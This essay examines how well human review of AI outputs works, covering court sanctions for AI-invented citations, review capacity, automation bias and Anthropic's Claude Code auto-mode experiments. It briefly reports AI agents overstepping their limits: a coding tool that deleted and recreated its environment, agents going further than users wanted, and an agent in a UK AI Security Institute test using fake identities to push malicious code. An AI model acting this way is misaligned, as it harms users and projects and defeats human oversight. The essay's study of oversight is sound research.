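The legal profession has formally adopted the comparison. Lawyers who manage or supervise others already had a duty to see that colleagues and assistants follow the profession's rules. In 2024 the American Bar Association, whose model rules most US states follow in some form, applied those duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, law firm managers must set clear policies on the use of generative AI, and how much checking an output needs depends on the tool and the task. Partners similarly check an associate's work more closely when the associate is new or the work is difficult.

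Courts have since dealt with many failures of this checking. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 decisions from around the world, of which 1,492 were American, according to a review by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the same month.

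The headline figure overstates how often professional review fails. Most of the American entries, 885, involve people representing themselves, who have no supervisor and often no lawyer to ask, while 587 involve lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 are flagged for a professional sanction. Where the list gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest is just over $110,000.

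The count also doesn't measure how often lawyers' checks succeed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* makes clear that the list leaves out fake citations that no court dealt with, so it misses any that a lawyer removed before filing. The steep rise also doesn't prove that sanctions fail to deter, because lawyers are using AI much more than they did. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

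Even so, it is hard to blame a lack of skill for any of those 587 cases, since any lawyer can look up whether a case exists. More likely, the lawyers checked the AI's work as they would have checked a person's. Junior associates misread cases and miss important ones, but they hardly ever invent one, so a partner has little reason to confirm that each case in a draft exists. Selective checking that works well for human errors can therefore miss cases that AI invents. Specialist software does not remove the risk completely. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that some legal research tools still produced false material 17 to 33 percent of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealing with a lawyer who had used one such tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel,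 warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted legal suppliers.

Invented cases are also easier to catch than some other errors. Hicks points out that AI can make arguments that subtly hurt the client. A database search wouldn't reveal this, so a lawyer would have to understand the case well enough to notice it.

Courts hold the human responsible and consider how that person behaves after an error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer was suspended in 2023 after discovering that the AI's citations were false, failing to tell the court and then falsely blaming a legal intern.

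A senior can sign off on work and take responsibility for its errors without having had much time to find them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in a Delaware case from November 2026, a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of the rules of professional conduct over false authorities in one brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said the filing had reached him at the last minute, but he still took responsibility for its errors.

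### The Amazon dispute

Software companies have long had engineers review one another's code before it goes live, so they are a natural place to treat AI as a junior colleague. It is disputed whether Amazon formally adopted this approach in March 2026.

According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon called a large group of engineers to a meeting after a series of failures in its online shop, one of which lasted nearly six hours. A briefing note seen by the newspaper described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the note, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

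Amazon denied this, telling Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such a sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In its own statement, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. It also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

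Other reporting complicates both accounts. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays the Financial Times' claim that somebody deleted the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting, and cites CNBC's report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. NDTV, drawing on Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 critical systems, in which two people had to review an engineer's work before any change. Such a rule would cover AI-assisted code without singling it out, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial. The sign-off rule reported by the Financial Times conflicts with that denial, and the published evidence doesn't settle whether Amazon ever put the rule into effect.

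The details of the failures are useful whichever account is right. In the one incident that Amazon connected to AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer treated the AI like a senior colleague, asking it a question and trusting the answer. Having a person between the AI and the shop did not help, because that person had no better information. In another outage, which NDTV says led to 6.3 million lost orders, somebody had released a change without the formal documentation and approval. That supports having a review, although a reviewer might also have missed the fault.

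A sign-off rule of the kind the Financial Times described would also give up the main advantage of a hierarchy, which is that senior engineers deal only with the problems juniors bring to them. They would instead have to read every AI-assisted change, including the good ones, so the amount of code the company could safely release would depend mainly on how fast they could read.

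## Volume and speed: how much human review is possible

Many critics of human oversight doubt that companies will let their reviewers' reading speed limit what they release once AI can produce far more. Their capacity argument runs as follows:

1. People can properly check only a limited number of outputs in a given time.
2. AI output has no such limit, and competition pushes companies to increase it.
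3. AI output will therefore exceed what people can check.
4. Reviewers will then approve outputs they have not checked, and their approval will become a formality.

*The Supervision Paradox* (2026), a preprint, makes almost the same argument. It adds that the law holds people liable for what AI systems do, so reviewers still bear the blame even when they can no longer check the output. It limits the argument to work in which mistakes have very serious consequences and no mechanical test can show whether an output is right, such as difficult medical judgements and court decisions. The argument does not cover mathematical proofs, because a computer can check them.

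In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim writes that AI systems now make millions of decisions per second, and that the idea of people supervising them one decision at a time is "a comforting fiction". Kazim runs Holistic AI, an AI governance company, and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### How many reviewers a million decisions need

The number of cases an organisation can properly review in a day is the number of reviewers, multiplied by the hours each spends checking, divided by the hours a proper check takes. The organisation can increase this number by employing more reviewers.

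Suppose an AI system makes one million decisions a day and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking each day's decisions would take about 33,300 hours. If each reviewer can manage six hours of checking a day, the deployer needs about 5,600 reviewers. If it has only 100 reviewers, they can do 600 hours of checking a day, or 2.16 seconds per decision.

| Decisions a day | Reviewers needed at two minutes each | Time per decision with 100 reviewers |
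|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 56 | 3 minutes 36 seconds |
| 100,000 | 556 | 21.6 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 5,556 | 2.16 seconds |
| 10,000,000 | 55,556 | 0.2 seconds |

A deployer could employ 5,600 reviewers, but it would be expensive. If the system's output doubles, the deployer needs another 5,600, while the extra computing may cost very little. Premise 1 is certainly true of a single reviewer, but whether it is true of an organisation depends mostly on how much the organisation can spend on reviewers.

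Premise 2 is true of only some work. The number of appeals limits how many rulings Nevada's tool can draft, and attendance limits how many mammograms a breast screening programme can read. In such cases a faster system mainly helps the staff catch up. Code and reports have no such limit, because somebody can always ask for more. Uber engineers who use AI agents heavily produce 52 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) than colleagues who use AI less, according to *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026). An engineering manager at Meta told Orosz that the company looks at each engineer's AI use when it assesses performance. That gives engineers a reason to produce more whether or not anybody has time to review it.

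### Queues

Delays begin before output reaches capacity, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and one reviewer, or a team working as one, deals with them in order. Then

average time in the system = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

Suppose reviewers can handle 100 cases an hour. If 90 arrive each hour, the average case takes 6 minutes from arrival to completed review. If 99 arrive, it takes an hour, although the workload is only a tenth larger. At 100 or more, the backlog grows without limit. This happens even at exactly 100 because reviewers can't make up for time when no case is waiting. A team that wants to keep the average at 6 minutes therefore has to be idle a tenth of the time, which a manager may well regard as waste.

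Oversight can still be meaningful when the queue is long. People in Nevada's backlog had to wait, but a referee could still give each case a proper hearing. Premise 4 therefore doesn't follow from premise 3 alone. A deployer with too many cases can let people wait, hire more reviewers or reduce the AI's output. Reviewers have to spend less time on each case only if the deployer does none of these.

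The model also shows why a manager who looks only at waiting times would favor shorter checks. A capacity of 100 cases an hour means 36 seconds per check. If reviewers cut that to 18 seconds, their capacity doubles to 200. With 100 arrivals an hour, the backlog, which had been growing without limit, disappears, and the average case is finished in 36 seconds, including the wait.

### Cigna's bulk denials

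In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in that time. The system behind the denials, PxDx, is more than a decade old and much simpler than current AI. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment, and if it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for rejection. Former employees said that doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

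At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. When a doctor individually reviewed a request for advance approval of an expensive procedure or medicine, Cigna allowed four minutes, according to later reporting by the same two outlets, reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. At that rate, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months' work for about 80 doctors checking six hours a day. An insurer with 18 million members could presumably have found 80 doctors, so a shortage of doctors did not rule out a real check.

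Cost was a more likely obstacle. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, said it had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost, so the denials were worth making only with almost no review.

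Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

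This defence has some merit, because a doctor can quickly confirm a mismatch if a policy really does exclude a treatment for a certain diagnosis. But a doctor who doesn't open the file cannot find out that the patient is an exception. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Appeals would reveal few such errors, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal against a PxDx denial.

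Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised a decision by a medical director, which Cigna read as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", in the words of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the court held that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan. It added that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

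The court had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so it has not found that the doctors were that quick. It dismissed the claim for the denied benefits and accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. The claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue. In August 2026 the parties asked for slightly later deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which would let written argument over whether the case can proceed as a class action last until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

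### Backlogs in code review and office work

Cigna's system was built around quick denials, so it is weak evidence of what happens when AI produces more than conscientious reviewers can check. Software development offers better evidence because its records show which pull requests developers reviewed.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports the results of a 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers, in which Faros AI, a company that analyses engineering data, compared teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, and their average pull request was 154 percent larger, which together imply about five times as much changed code to review. Review time rose by 91 percent, which looks like a bottleneck, but the number of bugs rose by only 9 percent, far less than one would expect if reviewers had given up. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from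 others in ways that affect all these figures.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for pull requests written by people. If growing output inevitably made review superficial, as the capacity argument predicts, the share should have risen.

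The result is less reassuring than it looks, because a recorded review may have been careless. The developer who had instructed the agent was the only person to review 40.1 percent of the agents' pull requests. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, the agents' work gets more independent review than people's; if not, it gets less. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible.

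Researchers also disagree about how closely reviewers look at agents' work. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests attracted less discussion than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments on the work of four of the five agents it studied. Both studies found that developers merged agents' work faster. That could mean careless review, but the second study suggests that agents' changes may be narrower and easier to assess.

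Reviewers in other kinds of office work describe a heavier burden. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* draws on an industry panel that Tate and Yang held for business students in New Zealand. A person with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject they know little about, and an expert then needs hours to correct it. Tate and Yang say the writer used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer 20 percent, and that those shares have now reversed. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". This is testimony from a panel, with no count of how often it happens, but it describes how too much output can lead reviewers to approve work without checking it.

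Review capacity can also shrink while output grows. A senior manager at a multinational company told Tate and Yang that the company planned to cut its engineering team by three-quarters within 18 months.

### When the harm is done before anyone can look

Enough reviewers could in principle handle any volume, but they could not necessarily handle any speed. If a person has to approve each action, a fast system simply waits and a queue forms. If the system acts by itself while people watch, harm builds up until they stop it:

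harm before the stop = harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to diagnose + minutes to stop)

More staff may shorten some of these times, but they cannot bring them down to zero.

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its automated trading for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, attributes the failure to a faulty software update. A technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new code on the system that sent Knight's orders to the market. Old, defective code on that server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with billions of dollars in positions it had not meant to take, and lost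 more than $460 million.

This was ordinary software, but an AI agent with access to a market could do the same. Knight's staff were on the loop, monitoring the system rather than approving each trade, which would have been impossible at 1,500 trades a second. Senior employees saw the unusual positions building up when the market opened. But the monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits the firm had set, and Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers malfunction too.

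Knight's staff also had time to prevent the failure. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation, which involved only eight servers, could have prevented the episode and its four million trades.

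An automatic limit would have helped as well. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop the trading. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second.

### Replies to the capacity argument

One objection to premise 3 of the capacity argument is that most outputs may not need individual review, so it may be wrong to compare human capacity with everything an AI system produces. If software sends only 1 percent of a million decisions to people, 56 reviewers can spend two minutes on each. Kazim proposes a similar arrangement, in which one AI system monitors another and passes serious risks to people, who set the rules. How well this works depends on which decisions are sent for review. If 10,000 of the million decisions are wrong and the selected 1 percent includes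 3,000 of them, even perfect reviewers will catch only 30 percent of the errors.

People can also check a rule instead of each result. Cigna's doctors could spend an afternoon deciding which diagnoses justify a nerve test, and their decision would cover thousands of claims. But a general rule would not help a patient with an unusual condition or meet the terms of a health plan that guarantees a doctor's decision on each claim.

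Better tools could also make review faster, which would challenge premise 1. *The Supervision Paradox* argues that somebody must then verify the tools' output, so the limit remains. That seems too strong, because a law firm can test once whether a program reliably finds invented court cases and then use it on thousands of briefs. A better objection is that the gain may not last. If a tool cuts a two-minute check to 30 seconds while AI output doubles every year, the review workload will return to its original level in two years.

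The preprint's remedy is to limit AI output to what people can properly check. This counts against premise 2, because a deployer or regulator that can impose such a limit can stop output from outgrowing review. The preprint describes the growth as irreversible, yet it treats output as the one thing people can control. Both claims can be true only if competition prevents companies from limiting output voluntarily and something else, such as a law or the threat of heavy losses, forces them to do it.

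Better AI might make hollow approval matter less, without refuting any of the four premises. If the error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the same number of unchecked decisions harms far fewer people. The preprint responds that errors never disappear, so total losses still grow if output grows enough. One million decisions at the old rate produce 10,000 errors, and so do ten million at the new rate. But each decision is ten times less likely to be wrong, which is what matters most to the person it affects.

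Finally, premise 4 is open to objection because people can delay or undo many actions. A reviewer who can hold a payment until tomorrow doesn't have to approve it unread today, and one who finds a mistake next week may still be able to reverse it. But some actions do damage even if they can be reversed. According to a Financial Times report quoted by Orosz, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let an AI coding tool make changes in December 2025, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Customers couldn't use a cost calculator for 13 hours.

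Undoing a mistake also requires somebody to notice it. The patient with the vitamin D deficiency, himself a doctor, got his money because he kept appealing. By Cigna's own estimate, 95 percent of people would not have appealed even once.

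## Attention and deference: what reviewers do when the system is usually right

A reviewer who has plenty of time can still let errors through. Suppose a referee in Nevada has half an hour to check each draft ruling, and the last 200 drafts were all correct. Draft 201 cites the wrong law, and the referee signs it anyway. This could happen in several ways:

1. The referee meant to check the citation but had stopped concentrating, because nothing had been wrong for so long. Psychologists call this a decline in vigilance.
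2. The referee was alert but accepted the citation because the tool had supplied it, without looking up the law. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence.
3. The referee decided not to check, because checking took time and almost never turned anything up.

The claimant loses whether the reviewer is inattentive, trusts the tool too much, or has deliberately stopped checking, but the remedies differ. A break may restore the reviewer's concentration, but it won't correct misplaced trust in the tool. A reviewer who has deliberately stopped checking needs a reason to start again.

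### Where these ideas come from

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described these problems long before generative AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, cited Mackworth's 1950 finding that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults and that automatic alarms have to do it. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combined two mostly separate lines of research, on automation bias and on complacency (monitoring a machine too little), and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete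 for the operator's attention. People who use AI agents are often in that position because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, they are trying to get their own work done while they supervise the agent.

### When it makes sense to stop looking

Deciding not to check can be perfectly reasonable. A reviewer who considers only their own time and losses should check an output if

e × d × L > c

where e and d are, as before, the AI's error rate and the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output, L is what the reviewer would lose by missing the error, and c is the cost of the check.

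Suppose a developer takes 20 seconds to read each command an AI agent proposes, reading catches half of the bad commands, and a bad command that runs takes an hour to repair. Reading then saves more time than it takes only if more than one command in 90 is bad. If one in 1,000 is bad, reading a command saves an average of 1.8 seconds of repairs. But if a bad command would destroy a 40-hour week of work, reading at that same error rate saves an average of 72 seconds per command, so the developer should do it.

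A sensible developer would therefore approve commands unread if they are easy to undo, and read the ones that could delete a database. But it is hard to tell which are which without reading them. L also includes only the reviewer's own losses, so a choice that is rational for a referee can be very bad for a claimant. A referee who signs a wrong ruling may never hear of it again, while the claimant goes without benefits.

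When someone checks an automated system less often, it is hard to tell whether they have become careless or are using their attention well. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* examines this question in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated, comparing a calculated best pattern of looking with what participants in earlier experiments did. People with consistently reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time, which one would not expect if they were growing complacent. The best pattern in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, so a reliable system does not always justify looking less.

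### Anthropic's planted commands

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user for permission by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace this default with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier decides which actions to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results of an experiment that compared the classifier with human reviewers.

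Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

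The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

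If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, little more than half a percentage point above the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed, where a second check would have been most useful.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like declining vigilance, but each tester faced only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who approved prompts without reading them may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Tiredness cannot be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they approved about five out of six even early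 in a session.

There are good reasons to be careful with the comparison. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions: it says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests. The environment was artificial, and testers had no work of their own to lose, so approving a command unread was less reckless than it would have been on their own computers. (Knowing that they were under evaluation should have made them more careful, which works in the other direction.)

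The experiment also did not compare false alarms, which matter because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones and be useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' ordinary work. That version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. There are no matching figures for the testers, so the experiment cannot show whether they or the classifier did better overall. Whatever their false alarm rate, the testers approved 910 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, so they provided little protection.

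Anthropic found a gap in the same direction in real use. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade them for harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different kinds of work.

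Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. A developer who sees one prompt before a risky change has a much better reason to read it than a tester who has just clicked through 50 harmless ones.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they read, because if 1 percent of commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 percent. The planted commands were needed to show that people also approve commands they should refuse.

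The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task. They are evidently willing to say no to the agent, so a general habit of deference doesn't explain the 97 percent. More likely, users find plans worth reading because a plan comes once, covers a whole task, and can waste hours if it is bad. That fits the idea that people choose what to examine closely. However, the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch problems, since they may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way.

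Reading an agent's plan closely and barely reading its commands may be a good use of limited attention, as long as the agent follows the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer who relies on the plan in this way will miss a harmful command that was never in it.

Many users have gone further and set up Claude Code to skip permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without permission, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users decided in advance not to review commands, so declining vigilance cannot explain their behavior. They may have been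 right about their own projects, but a company that counts on those prompts for human oversight would be relying on a check that its developers have turned off.

### Doctors and a failing AI system

Medical experiments give better evidence of automation bias, because they can compare what doctors conclude with and without the machine's answer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

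Boredom is unlikely to explain these radiologists' mistakes, because they were reading every image and the system was wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. That error rate is much higher than a hospital would accept from a real product, so the figures show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a doctor, but not how often that happens in practice.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice that an AI system was breaking down. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right 90 percent of the time in the first ten cases, 60 percent in the next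 ten, 50 percent in the third ten, and never in the last ten. In those last ten cases, the on-screen picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue to the malfunction.

Half the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half had to classify the sound themselves first, and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Researchers call the second procedure cognitive forcing. It is often proposed as a way to reduce automation bias, because a person who has already formed a view can compare it with the AI's.

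The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block they would have done better to accept every recommendation, because the AI was right 90 percent of the time. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working without it.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy there is also their catch rate. At 58 percent, it is far higher than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment, but tossing a coin would have given 50 percent.

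Forming a view first did not help. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who judged each case before seeing the AI's answer gave the right final answer in 52 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is not strong evidence that judging first does harm, but Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The physicians' first judgements did not become significantly less accurate from block to block. Because each case had only two possible answers, a physician who switched to the AI's answer in the last block always gave up a correct one.

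In the group that judged first, physicians became less sure of their first answers as the experiment went on, although those answers were about as good as before. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians, having heard that the system was 96 percent accurate, took disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, but when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

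The trial compressed a decline that might take months in a hospital into 40 cases, and the physicians had no patient to examine and no other test results. A real fault might be harder to notice, or a doctor might catch it because the patient was obviously ill. One trial also doesn't show that judging first is useless everywhere. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before making up their own minds became noticeably more likely to defer to it. The order probably matters in some settings, but a hospital can't assume that asking doctors to commit to a judgment first will protect patients from a failing system.

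### Recruiters and lenders who mostly ignored the AI

Reviewers can also fail by paying too little attention to the AI. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment on this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that each participant saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

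About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest received recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

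EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that participants were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. Participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. An earlier EU Policy Lab account (2024) reports that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Most would have earned more by following either system.

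The biased advice still affected the results. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, it turned into discrimination against women, and Italian applicants lost out too. A weak influence on each choice can add up if it is always in the same direction.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more when it agreed with them. That conclusion goes a little beyond their measurements, in which stated preferences affected choices about equally with either AI or with none. The experiment does clearly show that participants failed to treat good advice and biased advice differently, and a reviewer who rejects both equally often is no better a safeguard than one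 who accepts both.

The instructions reviewers receive may explain some of this. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they wanted more guidance on when to override an AI and more feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, so an employer who wants recruiters to stop discrimination would have to tell them explicitly.

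### Approving more and interrupting more

There is also evidence that people learn to supervise better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40 percent. Taken alone, that looks like growing complacency. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

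Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, moving from being in the loop to being on the loop. If they are watching the right things, they may catch more errors than someone who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day.

The figures fit that reading but don't establish it. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The people who reach 750 sessions are also not a random sample of those who started. And some interruptions may replace refusals, because a user who has turned off permission prompts can no longer stop an action by answering "no".

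In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Anthropic's own model sorted by the reasons people gave, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent when the user already had enough help to carry on alone. So a good part of the increase may have had little to do with catching mistakes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. Most turns presumably need no interruption, and the typical turn lasts only about 45 seconds, so this figure is weaker evidence of poor oversight than it may seem.

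People do sometimes stop a harmful action under pressure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test the institute ran in July 2026, in which an AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code into a real open-source project and the human maintainer refused to approve it.

Software is also easier to supervise from a distance, because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. A referee can't test a ruling that way and would have to redo much of the legal work to know when to step in. Anthropic concludes from its usage data that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, a rule that would also make its product slower to use. Its later experiment with planted commands gives that advice some support, since the approvals stopped so little. But to show that interrupting works better, someone would have to count the harmful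 actions that experienced users stop and those they let pass, and the February figures count only interruptions.

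## Skill: where competent reviewers come from

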